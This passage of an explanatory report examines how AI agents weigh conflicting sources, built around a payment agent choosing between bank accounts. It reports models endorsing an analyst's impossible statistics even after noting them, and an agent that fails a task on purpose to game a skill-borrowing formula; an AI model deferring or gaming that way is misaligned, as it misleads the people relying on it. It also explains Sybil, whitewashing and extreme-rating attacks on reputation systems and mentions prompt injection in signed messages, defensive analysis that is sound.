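so the 95 percent confidence interval should run from about 73.3 to 76.7 percent. In one version of the chat the analyst reported 72 to 78 percent, which is possible. In another, the interval was 74.97 to 75.03 percent, which would take a sample in the millions.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

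A score of 0 means the model's answer matched the average of the other three sources, and 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. If the others average 82 percent, the analyst's figure is 49 and the model's answer is 55, the score is (82 − 55)/(82 − 49), or about 0.82.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a plausible account of the method greatly increased the analyst's influence. Adding valid statistics increased it further, and adding impossible statistics instead had about 74 percent as much effect. Technical descriptions of methods that made no sense for the task had almost no effect. The models seemed to respond to whether the method sounded right, without checking whether it could have produced the numbers.

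When Pradhan and Goley showed the models only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible interval at least 95 percent of the time. In the chat, however, Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in its written reasoning only 15 percent of the time, and it still endorsed the analyst in about two thirds of those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one such interval suspicious, then said it would give the analyst significant weight.

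The 74 percent figure combines three scenarios that differ widely in difficulty. In the marketing scenario, even the best model spotted the flaw only 23 percent of the time when it saw the claim alone, so it could rarely have taken the flaw into account in a chat. In the customer scenario, Opus 4.5 named the analyst as the most credible source 98 percent of the time when the analyst's statistics were valid and 52 percent when they were impossible, so it did discount the most obvious error, but less than it should have.

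Instructions to check the numbers had mixed results. Pradhan and Goley conclude that they cause blanket scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. That conclusion seems slightly too strong for Opus 4.5. Telling it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the analyst's influence by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.05 when they were valid. A detailed checklist produced larger reductions, of 0.39 and 0.18. On Qwen3 32B, the checklist increased the influence of impossible statistics.

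Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models and tested the classifiers on a different scenario. When the models processed the claim alone, the classifiers separated valid from impossible numbers with an average score of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. When the models processed the whole chat, the classifiers scored 0.52 for one model and 0.56 for the other. The information may still have been present in a form these classifiers could not detect, but the result fits the models' behaviour.

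### Whether longer thinking helps

Four of the models in that study can answer with or without written reasoning, and impossible statistics influenced them about as much either way. Pradhan and Goley report that valid and impossible statistics differed in influence by no more than 0.03 for each model, although their prompting results list a gap of 0.08 for Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning slightly increased the effect of a plausible method in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and roughly doubled it in Qwen3 32B.

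Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 workplace questions designed to trigger six biases known from psychology. The study varied how much the models could reason before answering, up to 8,192 tokens. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. One of the biases was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. The number moved answers by an average of 16 percent of the scale, and more reasoning did not reduce this effect. Telling models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but only slightly, and the reduction could have been due to chance.

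The token limits did not control how long the models reasoned. With 8,192 tokens available, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79 percent of its responses. Kraishan's study therefore shows little about very long reasoning. It also has only five questions for each bias and none about the credibility of sources. Still, the results give the payment agent's developer a reason to record how many tokens the model uses, since it may not use all 19,000 tokens available before the cutoff for reasoning.

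Reasoning can still be useful, but a model that thinks longer about the same page gains no new information about whether the page is right. If the agent has a few minutes to spare, looking up a missing fact will probably help more than rereading the listings.

### The case for trusting institutions

It would be a mistake to treat every source preference as an error. Suppose government agencies are right 95 percent of the time on some kind of fact and anonymous accounts 70 percent, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree and exactly one is right, the odds in favour of the agency are

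(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 8.1

or about 89 percent. A model that treated the two equally would be ignoring useful information. These figures are invented, but any real difference in accuracy favours the more accurate source in the same way. It also takes almost no time to apply, which suits an agent with a deadline.

Schuster and colleagues say that trusting institutions is generally good, but that lobbyists can capture them and marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official account. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the models' preferences are desirable. Some of their results seem sensible, such as favouring a medical journal for medicine. Song and colleagues found that sites whose items met requests well tended to receive higher preference scores, so the models' preferences were not arbitrary.

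Other work also suggests that at least some models treat claims as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributed the same false answer to different sources. Models followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found more variation between models when it attributed wrong answers to sources described as 20, 50 or 90 percent reliable. Claude and Gemma models responded to the stated reliability, especially at 90 percent, but a Qwen model followed the wrong answer about equally often at all three levels.

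In the shopping and hotel searches, agents often stuck to their default preference even when better evidence arrived, passing over items that met more of the user's requirements. In those cases, they treated a good starting assumption as a final judgement.

Models can also trust a claim more because it is attributed to an institution that had nothing to do with it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, models were particularly likely to accept an answer that appeared as the official result of a lookup tool. Most were nearly as likely to accept it when a user just said that the tool had returned it. A payment agent could make the same mistake with an email whose sender claims to quote the registry.

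Even when the registry is genuine, a preference for it is only a reasonable starting point for estimating p, the probability that account A is right, because the model would probably favour the registry just as much if its entry were out of date.

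## Trust signals that can be computed in advance

The payment agent has at most 900 seconds to decide, but its developer has had months to prepare. A program can work out beforehand which digital certificates to accept and how often each directory has been wrong, so the agent only has to look up the results at 3:40. These results are trust signals, values that a program can compute quickly and use as evidence that a source or claim is reliable. Some describe where a claim came from, and others describe how its source has behaved before.

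### Checking a signature

A publisher that wants to sign its records generates two matching keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. To sign a record, the publisher's program computes a hash, a short value that changes completely if even one character of the record changes. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, which it sends with the record.

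Suppose the registry signs its entry for account A. The agent's program can check the entry in four steps:

1. It computes the hash of the entry it received.
2. It uses the registry's public key to test whether the signature fits that hash. The test fails if somebody has altered a digit of the account number or signed with a different private key.
3. It confirms that the public key really belongs to the registry. This usually takes a certificate, a statement linking a name to a key, signed by an authority whose own key the program already trusts.
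4. It confirms that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, that nobody has revoked it (for instance after a theft of the private key), and that the entry is recent enough to use.

The calculations take about a millisecond or less on an ordinary computer. Fetching certificates and lists of revoked ones takes longer, but the program can do most of that before the deadline.

It's easy to forget to check the entry's age. A signature stays valid after the entry goes out of date, so an entry that the registry signed two years ago still passes the first two steps even if the supplier closed account A last year.

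An entry that passes every step came from somebody who held the registry's private key, and nobody has changed it since. The account number can still be wrong. A clerk may have mistyped it before the registry signed the entry, or a fraudster posing as the supplier may have persuaded the clerk to change it. An authenticated message may also contain a prompt injection, as Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*. A signature would have exposed the false AP tweet of 2013 only if the stolen password had not also given access to the agency's signing key.

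### Content credentials and agent identity

Content Credentials apply the same method to photographs, video, audio and documents. The standard behind them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that supports the standard attaches a signed manifest to each file. The manifest can record which device or program made the file and when, what edits followed, and whether a generative model produced the content. It also contains a hash of the content, so that nobody can move the manifest to a different file unnoticed. Each supporting program that edits the file adds a new manifest and keeps the earlier ones, so a reader can trace the file's history.

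A photographer can get a fake picture signed by displaying it on a screen and photographing it with a signing camera. The camera will accurately record that it took a photograph. A real photograph of an old fire can also appear under a headline about a new one, with its credentials intact.

Some cameras, editing programs and image generators now attach Content Credentials, but most material online has none, and many websites remove them when they resize or convert a file. Missing credentials are therefore weak evidence of forgery. An agent that refused everything without credentials would refuse most of the web pages, directories and news reports it needs.

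Identity is less settled for agents than for websites. A web certificate can show that an agent has reached the domain it intended, but not how the domain's owner behaves, as Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list agent identity standards among the things that safety controls need but still lack.

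Xiong and colleagues studied one attempt to fill that gap, ERC-8004, which began operating in January 2026. It stores agents' identities on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite them. Each agent gets a number, an owner, a payment address and a link to a file describing its services. To change the payment address, the owner must supply a signature from the new address, which proves that somebody controls it.

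By 13 May 2026 the scheme had 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Only 3 percent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. On Ethereum, 53 percent had no link to a file. An agent therefore learns very little about a counterpart from its listing alone. Incomplete registrations can have legitimate explanations, because some owners reserve a name for later and some platforms register identities in bulk and pass them on to users.

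### Scoring a source by its record

Provenance cannot show whether the registry is usually right, but the company's own records can. Suppose that in 28 earlier cases the company found out which bank account was correct, and that the registry had been right 26 times and wrong twice. A simple way to turn this into a score is beta reputation:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The registry scores 27/30, or 0.90. Each of the three directories was right 20 times and wrong 8 times, which gives 21/30, or 0.70.

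The added 1 and 2 keep the score from jumping to extremes on little evidence. A source that the company has never used scores 0.50, and one correct claim raises it to 0.67 rather than 1.00. The score is the average of a beta distribution, the curve that results from treating every level of reliability as equally likely at the start and then updating on each outcome. The narrower the curve, the more certain the company can be about the source's reliability. The standard deviation is about 0.05 for the registry and 0.29 for a source with no record. A source with 50 good outcomes and 50 bad ones scores 0.50, the same as a new source, but the company knows far more about it, so the program should store the counts as well as the score.

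Trust signals computed in advance work only if someone eventually finds out whether the claims were true. A company paying bills often does, because suppliers complain when their money doesn't arrive, but an agent that answers questions may never learn whether it was right.

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested source reliability scores in question answering. Two small Llama models drew on six collections of Wikipedia documents with different amounts of planted error. After each answer, a program estimated how much each document had contributed. It added that amount to the score of the document's source if the answer was correct and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. The system performed 10.7 percent better than a centralised one using similarly unreliable data.

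This rule has weaknesses that the beta score avoids. It keeps a running total, so a source with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones can score 20 points, while a source with 10 right answers and no wrong ones scores 10. An accurate document also loses points whenever the other documents mislead the model into a wrong answer. The payment agent can avoid the second problem by scoring each source's claim separately, whichever account it paid.

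### Borrowing other people's experience

The company can score only the sources it has used. It could ask other companies about a new source, but it would then need to know how far to trust their ratings. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes a method for file-sharing networks, where anonymous users could spread fake files. The method gives each participant, or peer, one trust value for the whole network.

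Each peer i subtracts its bad experiences with peer j from its good ones and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides by the total across all peers, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. This makes c(i, j), the share of i's trust that goes to j, and prevents a peer from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings. A peer's own trust value is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the rater's trust. The raters' values depend on their own ratings in turn, so the program repeats the calculation until the values settle:

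new t(j) = (1 − a) × Σ c(i, j) × old t(i) + a × p(j)

The sum runs over all peers i. In every round, the last term returns a fixed share a of the trust to pre-trusted peers, which the network's operator chose in advance. p(j) is the fraction of that share that goes to peer j.

For example, let A be the only pre-trusted peer, and let a be 0.2. A gives 75 percent of its trust to B and 25 percent to C. B trusts only A, and C trusts only B. If all the trust starts with A, it spreads as follows:

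| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Final values | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

In round 1, for instance, B receives 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.60. These values are shares of the network's trust and always add up to 1. An agent therefore cannot treat B's 0.39 as the probability that B is right, the way it might use a beta score.

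The pre-trusted peer matters most when somebody cheats. Suppose one fraudster controls B and C, which rate only each other, while A has rated nobody. EigenTrust treats a peer that has given no ratings as if it trusted the pre-trusted peers. If the operator spreads p equally over all three peers, B and C end up with 91 percent of the trust. If A is the only pre-trusted peer, B and C get none, no matter how many good ratings they give each other.

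But if A then has one good transaction with B and still rates nobody else, all of A's ratings go to B, and the fraudster's two accounts hold 80 percent of the trust. In a larger network, such a mistake would usually have less effect, because A would also have rated many honest peers. The operator still has to choose the pre-trusted peers well, and the method cannot help with that choice.

### Fresh identities and false ratings

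A source with 5 good ratings and 15 bad ones has a beta score of 6/22, or 0.27. If its owner abandons the name and registers a new one, the score rises to 0.50. Computer scientists call this whitewashing, and it benefits the owner whenever a new source scores higher than one with a bad record.

The obvious remedy is to give new sources a lower starting score. If the developer changes the 2 in the formula to a 5, a new source scores 0.20 and the bad source scores 6/25, or 0.24, so it no longer gains by starting over as a new source. But an honest new source with a perfect record then needs nine good ratings to reach 0.70, instead of two.

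The owner can also keep the old name and create many other identities to give it good ratings, which is called a Sybil attack. If these identities submit 100 false good ratings, the source has 105 good ratings and 15 bad ones, and its score rises from 0.27 to 106/122, or 0.87. A new identity with the same 100 false ratings would score 0.99, above the 0.90 that the registry earned from honest ratings.

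The payment agent's scores are safe from this attack because the company counts only outcomes it has confirmed itself. They become vulnerable once the company imports other people's ratings. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 proof that no symmetric reputation function can be completely Sybil-proof. A symmetric function uses only the pattern of ratings and gives no participant a special position. EigenTrust is not symmetric because it gives its pre-trusted peers a special position, which is why they could shut out the fraudster above.

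### What happened to ratings in ERC-8004

ERC-8004 also has a reputation registry, where people and agents can rate the agents they have dealt with. An agent's owner and authorised operators cannot rate it, but any other account can, without showing that it has ever dealt with the agent. The owner can therefore open a new account, put a little money in it and use it to rate the agent.

To find such accounts, Xiong and colleagues used the fact that every new account needs some currency for transaction fees. They traced who first sent money to each reviewer and flagged groups of reviewers whose money led back to the same funder. Then they removed the flagged reviewers' ratings to see what was left:

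| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with ratings from flagged reviewers | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared funder does not prove fraud, because two strangers who withdraw currency from the same exchange can have the same first funder. Any such pairs among the flagged reviewers make the percentages too high. Xiong and colleagues did exclude funders that were programs on the blockchain rather than ordinary accounts. They also found that the largest groups moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than separate customers. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones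 were removed, the median agent's average fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain, so the flagged ratings did not always raise agents' scores.

Honest ratings would also have been hard to use. The system sets no scale, so the same field holds scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollar amounts. Of 764 ratings above 100 on Base, 730 were figures for the agent's revenue. The share of ratings without proof of a payment or a completed task ranged from 98.7 percent on Ethereum to 100 percent on BNB Smart Chain.

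The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. One extreme value can therefore move the average anywhere. To bring an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, an attacker submits

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have lowered its average to 0. The scheme's designers expected users to choose which reviewers to count and to rely on outside services for more careful scoring, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation services needed for this did not yet exist.

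Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop the extreme values but not the false praise. On each blockchain, the median agent needed only one more rating of 100 to bring its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, limiting how much each reviewer or funder can contribute, and tying ratings to real payments. A median normally protects well because an attacker has to supply about half of the ratings to control it, but rated agents on Ethereum had two ratings each on average, so half was often a single rating.

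Manipulating ratings is cheap compared with the money involved, though both amounts are small. On Base, agents whose income Xiong and colleagues could identify had received a median of about $0.70, roughly 259 times the cost of a rating. The study does not establish whether anyone lost money by trusting a false score.

### Ratings built from payments

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to make manipulation expensive by using payments instead of ratings. They studied x402, which lets an agent pay for an online service as part of its request. Their data cover 66 million payments, totalling $6.1 million, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The median payment was one cent.

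To calculate a new provider's trust rating for a buyer, the program starts with the providers the buyer already pays. It finds their other customers and looks at where else those customers spend money. The rating is the largest amount that could flow from the buyer to the new provider along these links if each link carried no more than the total payments behind it. Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $4, and another customer has paid $8 to the weather service and $8 to a map service. The buyer's $4 payment limits the flow, so the map service's rating for this buyer is $4.

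In Ramji and colleagues' preferred version, the first link's capacity grows with the number of customers who pay both services. If a second customer has paid each service $1, that link can carry twice $4, and the map service's rating rises to $8.

A fraudster who owns the map service can create a thousand fake customers, have them pay it, and lose only the transaction fees. But the fake customers also have to pay the weather service, and the fraudster doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars at honest providers can obtain a rating of at most m, no matter how many fake identities they use.

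They tested the ratings on 813 buyers who were about to buy from a new provider. Their preferred version ranked the provider that the buyer actually chose first in 22.8 percent of cases, compared with 3.7 percent for a ranking by total number of customers. Simply counting how many customers the buyer and the new provider had in common did slightly better, at 23.2 percent. Anduin's advantage over that simple count is the cost of an attack:

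| Buyers for whom the attacker reaches first place | What they spent in 90 days | Cost against the simple count | Cost against Anduin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest buyer | $12,612 | $1.86 | $291 |
| The 79 largest buyers | $37,566 | $53 | $5,490 |
| All 813 buyers | $41,331 | $358 | $8,259 |

Ramji and colleagues emphasise that reaching all 813 buyers would cost a fraudster 20 percent of what those buyers spend. A fraudster would more likely target only the largest buyer, which would cost $291, or 2.3 percent of that buyer's spending. That is still over 150 times the cost of attacking the simple count.

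The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays, and that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's service. It therefore doesn't cover a provider that serves customers honestly for a few months and then starts cheating. New buyers and new providers get no ratings until they have some payment history.

More importantly for an agent choosing between sources, the test measured whether a rating predicted the buyer's next purchase. Customers may keep buying from a data service without noticing its mistakes. In addition, 51.1 percent of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment. The payment agent's three directories may be free to use, which would leave no payments to analyse.

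Ramji and colleagues work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital currency behind most of these payments, and sells payment tools for agents. Circle would benefit if payments in USDC became the basis for trust between agents. This does not affect the proof, but it is a reason to want an independent replication, which should be feasible because the payments are on public blockchains. Ramji and colleagues also understate the competing signal, voluntary ratings. They put the number of ratings at fewer than 4,000 and cite Xiong and colleagues, whose tables add up to 155,300.

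### Separate scores for separate skills

A registry might be very accurate on company addresses but unreliable on bank accounts. A single score for both would overstate how much the payment agent should trust its bank details, so the record of 26 right and 2 wrong should include only bank details.

Xia and Wang measured how much such separation helps when choosing between agents. They analysed published results for 14 agents on 168 everyday tasks, each of which mainly used one of seven apps, such as a phone, a music player or a payment service. Always using the best agent overall would have completed 48.8 percent of the tasks, while using the best agent for each app would have completed 54.2 percent. This small gain almost disappeared on a harder set of tasks. The agents ran on models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o.

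Separate scores also spread the evidence thinly. If the company has confirmed 28 bank accounts through a registry but only two tax numbers, its score for tax numbers will be unreliable. A program can borrow evidence from a related skill at a reduced weight β. For two skills, Xia and Wang's estimate is

(n₁s₁ + βn₂s₂) / (n₁ + βn₂)

where n₁ and s₁ are the number of attempts and the success rate on the skill in question, and n₂ and s₂ are the same for the related skill. In their simulations, a weight of 0.1 captured nearly all of the benefit of borrowing when evidence was scarce.

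This formula is easy to exploit. Consider an agent that has succeeded at one easy note-taking task and has never tried a phone task. Its n₁ is 0, so its estimated success rate on phone tasks is β / β = 1, however small β is. When Xia and Wang added such an agent to the pool, the program sent it the phone tasks. The average quality of the chosen agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.94.

The best of the four defences compared was to borrow nothing for an agent that had never tried the skill itself. This stopped the attack completely until the attacker deliberately failed one phone task to qualify for borrowing. The attacker then needed 64 successes in note-taking to win the phone tasks again, and after two failures, 64 successes were not enough.

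Another possible defence, not among those four, is to keep the beta score's added counts. One note-taking success at a weight of 0.1 would then give (0.1 + 1) / (0.1 + 2), or 0.52, barely above a newcomer's score. But 100 such successes would still give 0.92. Borrowed evidence can reasonably help to rank sources that already have some record on the skill in question, but an agent should be much more reluctant to send money based on borrowed evidence alone.

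### Old records and betrayed trust

A score computed in advance describes the past. A registry that was reliable last year may have since lost the employee who kept it accurate. If both of its mistakes were among its last four claims, those four alone would give a score of 3/6, or 0.50, while the full record would still give 0.90.

One remedy is to count only recent evidence. Ramji and colleagues tried periods from 15 to 90 days with the same 813 buyers. With 15 days of payments, Anduin ranked the buyer's next provider first 12.9 percent of the time. The share rose to 24.7 percent with 30 days and fell slightly to 22.8 percent with 90, partly because a longer period adds providers to choose from. The best period for a registry of bank accounts could be quite different, since suppliers rarely change banks.

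A program can also let old evidence fade gradually. Say it multiplies all earlier counts by 0.9 whenever a new outcome arrives. This makes a large difference when a source turns dishonest after 100 good outcomes:

| | After 100 good outcomes | After 10 bad outcomes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beta score | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Beta score with fading | 0.92 | 0.37 |

After ten consecutive failures, the ordinary score still matches the registry's, while the fading score has fallen sharply. But fading also lets a bad source recover quickly. A source with only bad outcomes would rise from 0.08 to 0.63 after ten good ones. Fading also caps honest sources at 0.92, however long their records.

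Neither version detects a source's first deception. A fraudster could run an accurate directory for a year, earn a high score on small payments and then list a false account for one very large payment, with nothing unusual in the record beforehand. Counting each outcome equally makes this easier, because 28 correct answers about $50 invoices earn the same score as 28 about $50,000 invoices. The developer could weight outcomes by the amount paid, or keep separate scores for large and small payments. The fraudster would then need a record of accuracy on large payments, which takes longer to build but may still be worthwhile.

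Xiong and colleagues suggest making reviewers in ERC-8004 deposit money that they lose if a rating turns out to be false. The cost would rise with their influence. The same idea could apply to a source that vouches for a bank account. But a $1,000 deposit would do little to discourage a lie worth $50,000, and somebody would have to prove the lie before the fraudster withdrew the deposit.

A source can also mislead its users unintentionally, as the AP's account did after hackers got its password. A program can limit this risk by lowering a source's score when its behaviour changes suddenly, for example when a directory replaces many suppliers' accounts on the same day.

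In the payment example, the registry's two mistakes were far apart and nothing about the sources has changed recently, so the scores remain 0.90 for the registry and 0.70 for each directory. These scores measure how often each source has been right about bank accounts in general, so an entry the registry updated last week gets the same 0.90 as one it has not updated for six years, unless the company has enough past cases to score old and new entries separately.

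## Combining sources that disagree

At 3:40 the payment agent can look up a score for each of its four sources. The registry, which lists account A, has a score of 0.90, and the three directories, which list account B, have scores of 0.70 each. The agent still needs a rule for choosing an account based on these scores. Several rules run in well under a millisecond, but they don't all produce the same choice.

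### Following the best source, counting and weighing

Take-the-best follows the most reliable source that has an answer and ignores the rest. It chooses account A because the registry lists it. The program only needs to identify the highest-ranked source, so rough scores are enough. The rule fails when several weaker sources together provide better evidence than the best one.

Tallying gives every source one vote, so it chooses account B by three to one. The agent doesn't have to score the sources, but it needs some assurance that each one is right more often than wrong. Tallying does badly when sources differ widely in reliability, because an unreliable directory counts as much as a reliable registry.

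Log-odds weighting also adds up votes, but it gives a source that is right with probability p a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

The registry's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and each directory's is 0.85. The three directories total 2.54, so account B wins narrowly.

The formula comes from comparing two possibilities. Exactly one account is right, so either the registry is right and all three directories are wrong, or the reverse. If the sources make their mistakes independently, the probability that only the registry is right is 0.90 × 0.30³ = 0.0243, and the probability that only the directories are right is 0.10 × 0.70³ = 0.0343. If the two accounts seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is right is

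0.0243 / (0.0243 + 0.0343) ≈ 0.41

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, which gives the weights. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) sketches a proof along these lines that compares every pattern of right and wrong sources with its opposite. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that this weighting is the best possible when the sources are independent and the program knows each one's true reliability.

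The payment agent knows neither for certain. The registry's 0.90 comes from only 28 cases, and if its true reliability were 0.93, account A would win. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns that these weights can cause problems in practice and studies the effect of random errors in them. A source that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other side. That makes sense when there are only two possible answers, but when there are more, a source that is usually wrong gives little hint of which other answer is right.

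### What copying does to the result

If the directories copied one another, their three listings are worth only one. The comparison is then 2.20 against 0.85, and the probability that account A is right rises to

(0.90 × 0.30) / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70) ≈ 0.79

Two independent directories would not change the choice either, because their weights total only 1.69. Account B wins only if all three are independent.

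Over many payments with these four sources, the rules would be right this often:

| Rule | Choice today | Directories independent | Directories all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | A | 90% | 90% |
| Tallying (ties broken at random) | B | 85% | 70% |
| Log-odds, directories counted separately | B | 91% | 70% |
| Log-odds, matching directories counted once | A | 90% | 90% |

Counting the directories separately gains 1 percentage point if they are independent and loses 20 if they are copies, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of copying is below about 5 percent. That threshold depends on the scores in this example, but other sources can add little to one that is already 90 percent reliable.

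### When fewer cues are enough

Psychologists have studied take-the-best as a model of how people decide with little time or knowledge. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) tested it on the question of which of two German cities had more inhabitants. Simulated people knew some facts, or cues, about the 83 largest cities, such as whether a city had a team in the top soccer league. If they recognised only one of the two cities, they chose it. Otherwise they went through the cues from most to least reliable and stopped at the first one that favoured a city.

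Averaged over people with different amounts of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.6 percent for tallying and 65.7 percent for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that also allows for overlap between cues. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information out of 20, while the other methods used all 20.

Two other methods that used every cue scored only about 62 percent because they sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of over one the person recognised. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made those methods choose the recognised city too, the difference disappeared. The experiment therefore shows that most cues can be ignored with almost no loss of accuracy, but it gives little reason to think that ignoring them improves accuracy.

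Other work suggests that take-the-best can help when there is little data to learn from. With few examples, a method that estimates a weight for every cue can mistake chance patterns for real ones, while take-the-best only has to rank the cues. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) found that a version of the rule outperformed logistic regression on three of four datasets. On the fourth, which concerned mileage, regression did better except with the smallest training set. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) likewise argue that using less information can improve accuracy, depending on the environment.

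Take-the-best is a safe shortcut when the best source's log-odds weight exceeds the total weight of all the sources that disagree with it, because it then makes the same choice as the full weighted vote. For the payment agent, the registry's weight of 2.20 exceeds the combined weight of two independent directories but not three.

*Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) notes that both take-the-best and tallying ignore how cues vary together. Copied claims can therefore easily mislead an agent that uses tallying. Take-the-best is safe from copying among lower-ranked sources because it doesn't use them, but it depends entirely on the top source. If the registry is ranked first and somebody takes it over, the agent will accept its false entries even when every directory is accurate.

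A developer can also use a rule between tallying and take-the-best. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to propose and test theories of how people choose. One resulting theory raises each cue's reliability to a power k and adds up the results. This is the same as tallying when k = 0 and take-the-best when k is very large. In the payment example, the choice switches from B to A when k passes about 4.4. The evidence for this theory is about what people do, so it doesn't show which k a developer should use.

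Bogdan (2026) argues in *Free Energy Heuristics* that an agent unsure how reliable its evidence is can become overconfident by combining more of it. Under certain assumptions about that uncertainty, the best policy is to stop after a few good cues, and under stronger assumptions this policy exactly matches the take-the-best heuristic. Bogdan then tested seven language models on forecasts, dilemmas and unfamiliar scenarios. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on these questions but not on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clearest in the mid-sized and larger open models, less certain in the two most advanced models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. The experiments did not directly test conflicting sources, and the dilemma result depends on what counts as a good answer.

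### Detecting copies before the deadline

The choice between A and B now depends mainly on whether the directories are independent. *Data Fusion* (2015) counts two sources as copying if they take the same data, directly or through others, from a common source. Two directories that bought the same old list would therefore count as copying, even if neither took data from the other.

Shared mistakes are the best clue in sources like these. Accurate directories should agree because they describe the same world, but two independent ones will rarely list the same wrong account, as *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) turns this into a score for each value v that two sources share:

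ln(1 − s + s × P(one source lists v) / P(both list v independently))

Here s is the probability that a copier copies any particular entry. In the paper's example, s is 0.8, each source is right only 20 percent of the time, and the shared value is almost certainly false. The score is 3.89, which means the match is about 49 times as likely if one source copied the other as if they were independent.

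The same calculation works for two directories with scores of 0.70, if there are 50 possible wrong values as in that example. Copying makes the directories about 37 times as likely to share an entry that is 99 percent likely to be false, but only 1.35 times as likely to share one that is 99 percent likely to be true. If they list different accounts for a supplier, the odds of copying fall to a fifth of what they were. The company already knows the right account in 28 cases, so its program can add up these scores overnight and store the result.

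*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that this test works poorly when directories copy from a very accurate source, because they then share few mistakes. A directory might also copy only some of its entries. One sign is that its accuracy on the entries it shares with another directory is very different from its accuracy on the rest.

News reports need a different test because their text is longer and outlets often edit it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English-language articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. Most came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner, or syndication. Their program divided the opening of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and compared compact summaries of those sequences. It caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of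 the 600 rewrites produced by three language models.

To catch rewrites, Metales and colleagues measured what share of a later report's names, numbers, dates and quotations were missing from the earlier one. An independent reporter usually finds another witness or figure, while a rewrite mostly reuses the old ones. When they treated reports with less than 40 percent new details as copies, they caught 91 percent of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. They caught 74 percent when the model invented extra details, but only 17 percent of cases where real outlets had written different articles from the same source, because journalists usually add details.

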